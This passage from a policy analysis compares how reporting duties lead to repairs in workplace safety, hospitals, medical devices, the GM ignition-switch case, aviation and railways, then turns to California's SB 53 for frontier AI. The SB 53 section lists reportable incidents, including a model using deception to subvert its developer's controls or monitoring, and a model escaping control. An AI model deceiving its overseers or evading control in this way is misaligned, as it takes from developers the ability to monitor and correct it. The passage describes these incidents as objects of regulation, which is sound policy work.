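None of these studies followed individual faults from discovery to repair, so none directly tests whether a reporting duty speeds up repairs. Injuries could fall because of faster repairs, but also because of slower work, more careful staff or, at a few mines, closure. Christensen and colleagues found that companies under the disclosure rule became somewhat more likely to close their most dangerous mines. The inspector general's audit came closest to examining corrections, but it recorded whether OSHA had proof of a repair, not how long the repair took.

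In the table, a strong design is one whose comparison group gives a believable picture of what would have happened without the disclosure.

| Study | Who receives the information | Outcome | Direction of effect | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | Investors and the public (the regulator already had it) | Mine safety citations and injuries | Both fell | Strong, though the law followed a disaster |
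| Johnson | Local media and trade press (the regulator already had it) | Violations and injuries at other workplaces | Both fell | Strong, though violations are visible only where inspectors go |
| Romanosky and colleagues | People whose data a company lost | Identity theft complaints | Fell, but an earlier draft found no clear effect | Moderate |
| Kesari | People whose data a company lost and, in some states, a regulator | Identity theft complaints | Fell most with notice to a regulator, rose where laws covered low-risk breaches | Moderate |
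| Michaels | OSHA | Selected cases of hazards that employers fixed | Favourable, but cause unknown | Weak, with no comparison group |
| Department of Labor OIG | OSHA | Evidence of correction in OSHA's files | Missing in 37 of 63 employer investigations | Good for describing follow-up, but no test of cause |

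## Why do some mandatory reports lead to no timely fix?

OSHA's process failed near the end, when the agency closed cases without proof of a repair. A reporting duty can also fail much earlier. American hospitals fail to record about half of the harm their Medicare patients suffer, and some makers of medical devices report problems more than six months after learning of them. The US car safety regulator received reports about a deadly ignition switch for ten years without working out what they meant. In the hospital and car cases, more reports would have done little good without more people able to investigate them.

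### Harm that hospitals never record

A hospital can't report harm that its staff haven't noticed or written down. To find out how much hospitals miss, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) looked for harm among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Investigators then surveyed hospitals about 266 of the harm events they found. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the hospitals had left 49 percent of these events out of their incident reporting and surveillance systems, and that it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16 percent.

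That leaves 94 events that the hospitals had definitely recorded. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside authority, and they reported five. Fifteen events are too few for a reliable compliance rate. But even if the hospitals had reported all 15, the authorities would have heard about only 6 percent of the 266 events, plus any reportable ones among those the hospitals had missed.

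When hospitals failed to record a patient harm event, it was often because staff did not think of it as harm or said that recording it was not standard practice. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions of harm. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and fewer still led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring.

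Hospitals have become better at recording harm. In 2012 the inspector general found that they missed 86 percent of harm events, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026). In the later survey the share was at most 65 percent, even counting every unclear case as missed. Safety improved much less. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* puts the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who came to harm at 27 percent in October 2008 and about a quarter in October 2018. Two measurements can't show what better recording achieved, but they give no sign that it made hospitals much safer.

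Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argued that health care had spent 15 years building online forms, categories and databases but had neglected investigating incidents and changing practice afterwards. Patient Safety Learning's summary of the article, also titled *The problem with incident reporting*, gives his conclusion as "we collect too much and do too little". He wanted health services to invest in investigating incidents and sharing the lessons.

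Macrae's complaint and the finding that hospitals miss half of all harm can both be true, because a hospital can collect many reports of minor events and still overlook serious ones that its definition of harm leaves out. And if a hospital that investigates ten events a year starts recording twice as many events as before, it will still investigate ten unless it adds investigators.

*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, defends large collections of reports. It came from a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care in England and Wales. The group agreed that simply seeking more reports was undesirable, but it had developed a method for learning from existing ones.

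Recommendations have not solved the problem either. In 2012, the inspector general advised two federal health agencies to give hospitals a uniform list of events to report, according to AHRQ PSNet's description of its report. In 2025, it was still asking the same agencies to agree on what counts as harm. The agencies accepted the 2025 advice but had not carried it out when the inspector general last updated its list of recommendations. The inspector general had also closed a related recommendation, that hospital inspectors be made to give priority to patient harm, even though the responsible agency had not acted on it.

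These recommendations were about how to run a reporting system. Advice about a particular danger, such as a confusing drug label, might work better because a hospital could act on it at once. But someone has to investigate an incident before anyone can write that advice, and hospitals rarely investigate.

### Device reports that arrive months late

The manufacturer of a medical device usually knows about a failure before the regulator does. Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined how quickly manufacturers reported deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between September 2019 and December 2022. Physician's Weekly reports that 3,028 manufacturers submitted about 4.4 million first reports in that time, nearly two-thirds of them about malfunctions. Manufacturers met the 30-day deadline in 71 percent of cases.

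Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* breaks down the rest:

| When the manufacturer reported | Number of reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unclear, because dates were missing or invalid | About 690,000 | 15.5% |

TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns* says that manufacturers submitted nearly a third of reports late, but that figure includes undated reports, some of which may have been on time. Manufacturers were certainly late with 13.5 percent of all reports, or 16 percent of those with usable dates. The length of the delays is more worrying, since two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months.

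Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body, and continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar, had especially high rates of late reporting. The problem should be easier to fix because so few companies and devices account for most of it. If those three companies had met the deadline, the share of reports known to be late would have fallen from 13.5 percent to about 6 percent.

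These counts don't show that a late report delayed the correction of any particular device, but late reports could cause such delays. Suppose a pump fails ten times a month, and FDA staff would notice the pattern once they had 50 reports. If every report arrives a month after the failure, they would have 50 after six months. If half the reports take seven months instead, they would have 50 after nine. Patients would use the faulty pump for three more months, although the manufacturer knew about every failure.

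In this case the report itself was missing. A recommendation could not have replaced it, because only the manufacturer knew about the fault. The FDA would gain more by enforcing the deadline against the few companies responsible for most of the delay and by rejecting reports without a valid date.

The study's other lesson is that a regulator shouldn't depend entirely on manufacturers. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial published with the study, which called for active surveillance using data from routine health care. Researchers could then look for patients whose devices had failed without waiting for the manufacturer to report the failures. According to the editorial, the existing database could still be a useful supplement, particularly if the FDA corrected some of its faults.

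### Ten years of reports about an ignition switch

The US car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can demand information from manufacturers and force them to recall dangerous cars. The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act of 2000 let it require "early warning" data every quarter. Some of the data are only counts, such as the number of warranty claims about brakes, and NHTSA can't trace these to a particular car. But manufacturers must also send every claim or notice of a death or injury, and field reports describing individual failures.

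In several General Motors (GM) models, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee knocked the keys. The engine then cut out, and the car lost its power steering, power brakes and air bags. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, sets out what NHTSA knew and when:

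| Date | Information NHTSA had | What its staff or contractors did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver's complaint that a Saturn Ion had cut out three times when a knee hit the keys | Filed it partly under headlight switches |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's account of the same fault in a Chevrolet Cobalt | Did not connect it to air bag failures |
| April 2007 | A report by NHTSA's own crash investigators, naming the switch as a possible reason why air bags had failed in a fatal crash | The defects office did not review it |
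| June 2007 | A state trooper's report on the same crash, supplied by GM, making the same link | Two employees read it, and neither noted the link |
| November 2007 | A proposal to investigate air bag failures in Cobalts and Ions, citing four deaths | Rejected it without recording why |
| February 2010 | Findings on a second fatal Cobalt crash with the switch out of position | Two employees read them, and neither passed them on |
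| May 2011 | An analysis of 22 models with possible air bag problems, ranking the Cobalt fourth for deaths and second for injuries | Opened no investigation |

GM told NHTSA on February 7, 2014 that it would recall the first 619,122 cars. More than ten years had passed since the complaint about the Ion, and more than six and a half since GM had supplied the trooper's report. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

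The trooper's report is the best evidence that NHTSA had enough information to find the fault. While investigating a single crash, the Wisconsin police searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions turning off on the road, and concluded that the same thing had probably stopped the air bags from inflating.

### Why NHTSA missed it

Some of the reported data were poor. GM filed three documents about the same fault under engine, electrical and steering codes, and told NHTSA that a fatal crash described in a trooper's report had involved none of the listed systems. Manufacturers had 24 codes to choose from for vehicles with perhaps 15,000 components each, and NHTSA analysts would not advise them on which to use. NHTSA staff said some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

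NHTSA did little to check what it received. It had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records, and the head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims before admitting it in 2014. NHTSA discovered in 2004 that a maker of recreational vehicles wasn't sending the required data, and took no action for almost ten years.

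The warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they were. Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled, and drivers sent more than 9,000 complaints. Many of GM's reports would have concerned other faults, so NHTSA had to pick out the few relevant reports and complaints.

A single overloaded employee was the first to screen complaints. In 2014 he received about 330 a day and spent roughly half his time on other work. If he worked an eight-hour day, he had about 44 seconds for each complaint. He set aside about 90 percent and forwarded the rest to eight colleagues. His sorting did not favour the dangerous cars. In the last year or so before the recall, he forwarded only 3 percent of complaints about the models with the faulty switch.

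Lack of skill did as much damage as lack of time. Employees who interpreted the statistical tests told the auditors they had no background in statistics. The office also hadn't worked out what results to expect from cars without a defect, so it couldn't tell real warnings from chance. Three people who screened air bag incidents had no training in air bags. The panel that rejected the 2007 proposal assumed the air bags hadn't deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road.

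Some failures were more basic. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's screening software could not read, and nobody noticed until after the recall. The auditors found that NHTSA staff had reviewed one of the 13 field reports from that period that may have concerned the ignition switch.

The office also followed up poorly. A senior official wrote in 2007 that the reports of fatal crashes looked like something to "jump on". The office assigned one screener to monitor the problem, and nobody took over when the screener left in 2008.

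NHTSA had a partial defence. One of its investigators had found that the Cobalt and Ion drew air bag complaints at about the same rate as similar cars, and later that complaints were falling. NHTSA told the Senate in 2014 that it had reviewed the data several times without finding enough evidence to open an investigation, and that GM had held critical information. But the 2011 analysis undermines the argument from complaint rates. The Cobalt ranked 15th of 22 models for complaints, which drivers send voluntarily, but near the top for the death and injury reports that GM had to submit. The mandatory reports gave a better warning than the voluntary complaints, but NHTSA still did not investigate.

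### The duty GM broke

Besides filing early warning reports, a manufacturer has a simpler duty to tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its cars have a safety defect. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted that it had missed this deadline and agreed to pay $35 million.

That was the legal maximum. The law allowed a penalty of $7,000 for each vehicle, or about $15 billion for the 2.19 million cars in the recall, but it capped the total for a related series of violations, so GM paid about $16 a car. If the repair cost a hypothetical $50 a car, a company that weighed only the repair against the penalty would expect to save money by staying silent unless it thought its chance of being caught was above 76 percent. GM had a stronger reason to come forward because it also had to compensate victims, but the penalty added little to that reason.

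NHTSA could also have pressed GM harder. After the recall, the agency reviewed its own conduct and concluded that both it and GM had contributed to the delay. Automotive Fleet reports that when NHTSA asked about crashes in which air bags had failed, GM gave few details and claimed legal privilege, and the agency did not insist on more. NHTSA could have compelled an answer before opening a formal investigation, but three of its eight complaint screeners didn't know that.

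In March 2014 NHTSA finally demanded a report from GM, with answers to a long list of questions due by April 3. GM did not answer fully. Unlike the defence nuclear board, NHTSA could fine a company for delay, and GM agreed to pay $7,000 a day until it handed over its internal investigation, due by June 30. The total would be at most $616,000, which is trivial for a company of GM's size.

### Would a recommendation have found the switch sooner?

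A published recommendation might have helped in April 2007, when NHTSA's crash investigators linked the switch to the air bags in an internal report that the defects office didn't review. If those investigators had worked for an independent board like the NTSB and had publicly recommended that GM and NHTSA examine the switch, a duty to respond would have forced someone at NHTSA to read and answer the recommendation. Journalists and accident victims' lawyers could have read it too.

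However, NHTSA has a poor record of acting on advice. At the end of 2025, it had even more open NTSB recommendations with unacceptable responses than the FAA did. In October 2011, the department's inspector general recommended that NHTSA work out how many people it needed to work on defects and what skills they should have. NHTSA delivered that assessment in April 2015, after the ignition switch scandal. It also wrote a training plan for investigators in response but had not put it into effect, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016). A recommendation about the switch could have drawn attention to the fault, but the same untrained staff would have had to judge it.

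### What more staff achieved

The recall led to changes at both GM and NHTSA. The consent order required GM to give NHTSA a monthly list, for a year, of every safety issue the company was considering. It also barred GM from delaying a recall decision because it had not yet found the precise cause of a defect. The head of NHTSA's screening division had likewise wanted a root cause before proposing an investigation, although the agency's lawyers thought a pattern of severe failures was enough to force a recall.

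NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations in 2015. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Formation of New NHTSA Safety Teams* (2015) announced that three outside experts would oversee reforms and described a budget request that would roughly double the defects office's staff and triple its funding.

According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), NHTSA's vehicle defect divisions and two supporting divisions grew 63 percent, from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021. Yet NHTSA opened an average of 17 preliminary investigations a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 from 2015 to 2017.

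Investigations remained slow. The auditors examined 27 from 2018 and 2019, and 26 had missed the agency's own time targets. Preliminary investigations had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. In a sample of eight investigations from 2021, seven missed their targets, and the preliminary ones averaged 296 days. The lower average is weak evidence of improvement, because half of the eight were still open when the auditors counted and the final average was bound to be higher.

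NHTSA even missed deadlines set by law. Anyone can petition it to investigate a possible defect, and it must grant or deny the petition within 120 days. It took 695 days to deny one petition from April 2018. Staff blamed a surge in correspondence, waits for manufacturers' answers, and the time managers needed to word refusals tactfully.

The auditors also found that 41 percent of the office's records on possible defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks, lacked the scores meant to show which were most urgent. In an earlier audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2018) found that weak checks on information from manufacturers were also hindering NHTSA's oversight of recalls.

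The number of investigations is an imperfect measure of NHTSA's work, because manufacturers often recall cars after informal discussions with the agency. In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and opened only 88 investigations of all kinds. Some of the new employees may have prompted recalls without an investigation. The long delays are harder to excuse, because investigations are needed when the manufacturer has not agreed to act.

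Capacity can also shrink again. In February 2025 NHTSA cut 4 percent of its workforce of about 800, according to Shepardson (2025), *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*, though it remained considerably larger than before it expanded by 30 percent under President Biden. Even so, its defects office opened 28 investigations between mid-March and the end of November 2025, up from 21 in the same months of 2024, according to a count in *Open for Business* by the law firm Sidley.

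## Does protecting those who report work better than compelling them?

A company can only report what it knows, and the employee who knows about a mistake is often the one who made it. Aviation regulators have tried to get such employees to speak up by promising not to punish them. The main American scheme is voluntary, while Denmark made reporting compulsory and gave people who report immunity in the same law. Reports then rose sharply in Denmark, but because these changes came together, it is unclear whether compulsion or protection contributed more to the rise. An earlier Danish episode suggests that protection mattered a great deal.

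### Why pilots write to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

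The FAA wanted to collect and share reports of such near misses, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that this role would make people less willing to trust a scheme it ran itself. So it paid NASA, which neither enforces aviation rules nor investigates crashes, to run one.

Since April 1976, anyone who sees a safety problem in American aviation has been able to report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). An analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter but keeps the details of the event. If the report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA alerts an organisation with authority over it. NASA also puts the most useful reports in a public database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter. In return for the information, an FAA circular and a federal regulation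 protect reporters from punishment.

An alert amounts to a recommendation, because NASA cannot make the recipient act on it. Some of the scheme's main successes came when a body with more power acted on what the reports revealed. ASRS contributed, for example, to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential tasks during critical stages of flight. In its anniversary account, NASA counts more than 8,150 alerts since 1976 but does not say how many led to a repair.

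NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, Linda Connell, then the system's director, said that about ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days but fully processed only 20 percent. Full processing meant contacting the person who filed the report and adding a summary to the database.

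The reports show that a hazard exists but not how common it is, because they come only from people who chose to file them. Pilots filed 69 percent of the February reports and air traffic controllers 3 percent, but those shares are weak evidence of which group sees more danger. People who fear a penalty also have an extra reason to file, so possible rule violations probably make up a larger share of the reports than of everyday problems.

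Trends are just as hard to interpret. Reports to a smaller voluntary scheme for charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists better safety, milder weather and fewer people bothering to report as possible reasons.

### What Denmark changed in 2001

Denmark had voluntary reporting of aviation incidents in the 1990s. In 1997 the country's freedom of information act required the aviation regulator to disclose the reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the regulator.

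Air traffic controllers were also not reporting aircraft that had come too close together, because they feared punishment for their part in it. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the problem on prime-time television. The next year, parliament unanimously changed the law.

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the resulting law, which required pilots, controllers and certified mechanics to report safety events or risk a fine. If they reported within 72 hours, nobody could prosecute or discipline them on the basis of the report, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching a report's confidentiality was an offence. The law therefore increased the risk of staying silent and reduced the risk of reporting, which are the two parts of the self-reporting condition.

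The immunity covered only people who reported. If a pilot reported that a controller had let two aircraft come too close, the controller was immune only after reporting the same event. Each therefore had a reason to report without waiting to see whether the other would.

Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year after the law changed, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety. The earlier 15 all seem to have concerned losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Naviair received 40 to 50 reports of that kind after the change, roughly three times as many as before. The rest of the increase came from other events that controllers had rarely or never reported.

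Reports from pilots rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Some of that increase may have been a recovery from an earlier drop. If, when the law took effect, pilots were still filing half as many reports as in 1996, they would have had to double their reports to return to the 1996 level. But the increase lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to early 2007.

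The Danish government credited the changes as a whole, and its figures can't be used to separate their effects. The fall in reports after 1997 is more informative, because reporting was voluntary throughout and the main change was that people could no longer count on confidentiality. Losing that assurance may by itself have halved the number of reports. Denmark never tried compulsion without protection, so there is no comparable figure for the effect of compulsion alone.

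The best-documented correction concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The regulator noticed many reports of events that could have led to one, and in autumn 2002 it began a campaign aimed at airlines, flying clubs, training schools and air traffic control. Its analysts traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights.

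Reported incursions in private flying rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The campaign may explain the rise, because it made pilots more alert to incursions, and it may also explain the fall. But the numbers are small, and Christensen offers no comparison group. The same pattern would appear if pilots had reported incursions eagerly for a year and then lost interest in reporting them.

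### Protected people, obliged organisations

In 2003 the European Union adopted a directive calling for mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting in every member state. Denmark had to change its rules only slightly. Britain had also combined mandatory and non-punitive reporting. Paylor (2007) described mandatory reports to the regulator as the top layer of the British system and non-punitive reporting as a cornerstone of safety in its air traffic control.

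The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 pairs compulsory reporting with a voluntary channel. According to *Reporting culture*, guidance from Finland's transport agency, Traficom, most reports in a healthy system concern minor events. The voluntary channel matters because no legislator could list all of those events in advance.

The European regulation differs most from ASRS in what happens after a report. NASA sends an alert and leaves any action to the recipient. European law protects the person who reports, but it also requires the organisation responsible for fixing the problem to analyse the risk by set deadlines, and the authority to step in if the remedy is inadequate.

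### Close calls on American railways

Railway workers in the United States had more reason than most to distrust their employers. Managers traditionally disciplined workers for breaking safety rules. Under a 1908 law, an injured worker's compensation also depends partly on how much the worker was to blame, so the worker and the employer each gain by blaming the other.

In 2007 the railway regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), began testing the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), a voluntary scheme modelled partly on ASRS. A worker sends a report to an outside body, now NASA, which removes the names and passes it to a team at the railway made up of union representatives, managers and FRA inspectors. The team looks for causes and proposes remedies, and senior managers decide whether to adopt them. Workers can be protected even for some mistakes that managers would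 discover anyway, such as damaging a misaligned switch by driving a train through it.

*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed two freight and two passenger railways for five years each. Derailments fell by between 20 and 41 percent at three of the four sites. Injuries fell at one site, disciplinary hearings fell at two, and measures of safety culture improved at all four.

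This evidence is better than that from ASRS because it includes accident counts as well as reports, but it is still far from conclusive. The railways weren't chosen at random, and not all of the falls in derailments were statistically significant. At one site, the 30 percent fall applied to periods when workers used the scheme heavily, and something else, such as more committed managers, could have caused both the fall and the heavy use.

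Confidentiality also slows the process. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that NASA took 30 to 90 days to process a report, holding every report for at least 30 days to make the reporter harder to identify. By comparison, OSHA gives employers 24 hours to report an amputation. NASA can warn a railway about an urgent event sooner, but the warning can still take up to five days.

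Multer and colleagues also sorted 232 corrective actions that railways had recorded:

| Type of action | Share |
|---|---|
| Rules, training, supervision and coordination | 43.5% |
| Signs, job aids and other communications | 27.2% |
| Safer equipment, software or physical barriers | 15.5% |
| Workers' behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment | 13.8% |

Few of these actions changed the equipment itself. A team could sometimes put up a sign on its own authority, but anything expensive needed approval from senior managers, who could postpone or refuse it. As with the NTSB's recommendations, the people who controlled the money decided whether to make the repair.

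A legal promise of protection may also fail to convince workers. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial of a reporting scheme at three terminals of a large freight railway. Workers doubted that the scheme would keep their names secret or protect them from discipline, probably partly because the trial was due to last 12 months and the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. Their reports often lacked the detail the teams needed.

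The teams also did not share their lessons. One found that its terminal was using outdated terminology and corrected it there. Its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they had not proposed a wider correction. GAO had already found that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) and NASA were not following leading practice in sharing the scheme's lessons with the industry. The FRA's *Risk Mitigation Success Stories* (2024), a newsletter about corrective actions that followed C3RS reports, is one attempt to share those lessons.

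### Does punishment silence people, and does immunity make them careless?

Most of this evidence fits the claim that fear of punishment stops people from reporting. But little of it measures that fear separately, and the Danish collapse followed publicity rather than prosecution.

In 1998 a Delta jet abandoned its take-off in Amsterdam because a towed Boeing 747 was crossing the runway. Three controllers were prosecuted, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, cited the case as an example of how unwarranted prosecution creates a "don't get caught" culture in which people report little. If Eurocontrol is right, prosecution can discourage reporting even when no one is punished.

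People seem to report much more fully when nobody is to blame. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. But a bird strike may also leave damage that is hard to hide, so the lack of blame may not fully explain the high rate.

The opposing argument is that people take more care when they know they can be punished for carelessness. Critics reply that the threat of punishment can't deter people from taking risks they're unaware of. Each argument fits some cases. A controller who misreads a screen at a busy moment isn't thinking about a fine, but one deciding whether to work a double shift might be.

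Non-punitive schemes are meant to separate these cases. One method GAIN Working Group E recommends is the substitution test, which checks whether another competent, well-motivated person with similar training could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual achieves little.

A Danish controller who reported a mistake was immune from punishment but could still face retraining, restricted duties or the loss of certification if the report revealed a lack of competence. The employer could take these steps to restore safety but not to penalise the controller.

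American freight railways argued that C3RS would protect "repeat offenders". The Rail Passengers Association, which took part in the talks and favoured the scheme, says the railways never produced an example. Some managers told Multer and colleagues that the scheme could become a "get out of jail free card" if union representatives cared more about shielding colleagues than about finding remedies.

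Derailments fell at three sites during the trials, and disciplinary hearings fell at two. If immunity had made workers much more careless, derailments should have risen. The results are evidence against the idea that abuse of immunity outweighed its benefits, though a few people may still have abused it.

### Protecting a worker and protecting a company

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals and may not apply to companies. A pilot who admits a mistake risks a job or a licence but doesn't pay for the repair, so immunity removes most of the pilot's reason to stay silent. A company still has to pay for the repair even if the regulator waives its fine.

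Protecting a company also limits the regulator more than protecting an employee does. If a controller has immunity, the regulator can still make the controller's employer change a dangerous procedure. If the employer has immunity too, the regulator may lose the power to require a repair. The EPA's self-audit policy avoids this by reducing fines only for companies that correct the violation.

Under C3RS, the FRA protects workers from discipline and participating railways from its own sanctions for the events they report, so we can't tell from the fall in derailments which protection mattered. But protection from the regulator doesn't seem to attract railways much. By 2019 no dedicated freight railway belonged to the scheme, although two had taken part in the original trials.

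In March 2023, all the largest freight railways promised to join C3RS. That August, Luczak reports in *AAR*, their trade association said they remained committed but that talks with the FRA had stalled. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, says the railways wanted a weaker version that would let them discipline workers, and that the FRA later shut down the group considering C3RS for the whole industry. By then, 30 short line and passenger railways were taking part.

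That dispute shows why the two kinds of protection can conflict. A company may welcome immunity for itself but still want the power to punish employees who reveal its faults.

Wei and Heim argue that a single scheme rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters the reports that learning requires. They suggest that AI might need a separate system for each. European aviation takes another approach and treats the employee and the employer differently. At an AI company, whistleblower rules or a confidential channel would protect an engineer who discloses a near miss, while the company would still have to report it and fix the cause.

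## What must AI developers report now, and which AI overseers can only advise?

California law already protects some AI employees who disclose dangers and requires their employers to report a narrow class of serious incidents, but the state can't order a company to fix the problems it reports. New York and Illinois will apply similar laws from January 2027. The European Union can demand more information and, for the most capable models, force changes. The British and American government institutes that test advanced models have no such powers and depend on companies to cooperate.

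### Who must report in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the original training run and 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning is over the threshold.

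Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed this threshold today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm adds that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes nearly every major developer in the world.

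SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but it penalizes only large ones for failing to do so. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, which the statute defines as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury"
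- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.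 A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

Only SB 53's category for deception covers near misses. If a thief copies a model's weights but nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report it. The same is true if a model escapes its developer's control and damages another company's computers, unless the model deceived the developer or the damage was catastrophic. The act doesn't say exactly when a catastrophic risk has materialised, but the natural reading is that the harm must reach the scale in the definition.

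An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to opponents by limiting some categories to events that actually cause harm. The act's whistleblower protections still use a broader definition, which includes the theft of model weights that damages property without injuring anyone. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but not what the company must report.

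The statute requires reports only of incidents that meet its definition of a critical safety incident. Official summaries can make this duty sound wider. When he signed the law, for example, the Governor of California (2025) announced a way to report "potential critical safety incidents".

### What goes into a report, and when

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

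The state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to explain the cause, propose a remedy or say whether other companies' models might have the same fault. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

The duty therefore covers only step three of the seven from event to correction. A developer could report on day 15 that a model had deceived its monitors, never tell the state why, and still comply. European airlines, by contrast, must follow their first report with a risk analysis and details of any action they plan.

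Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These assessments can matter months before a model's public release, because companies use unreleased models for their own research and programming. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." The state could learn of a danger from these summaries before it causes a reportable incident, although the developer decides what to include.

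### What California can do with a report

The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. The office or the Attorney General can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand further information about an incident or to order a repair.

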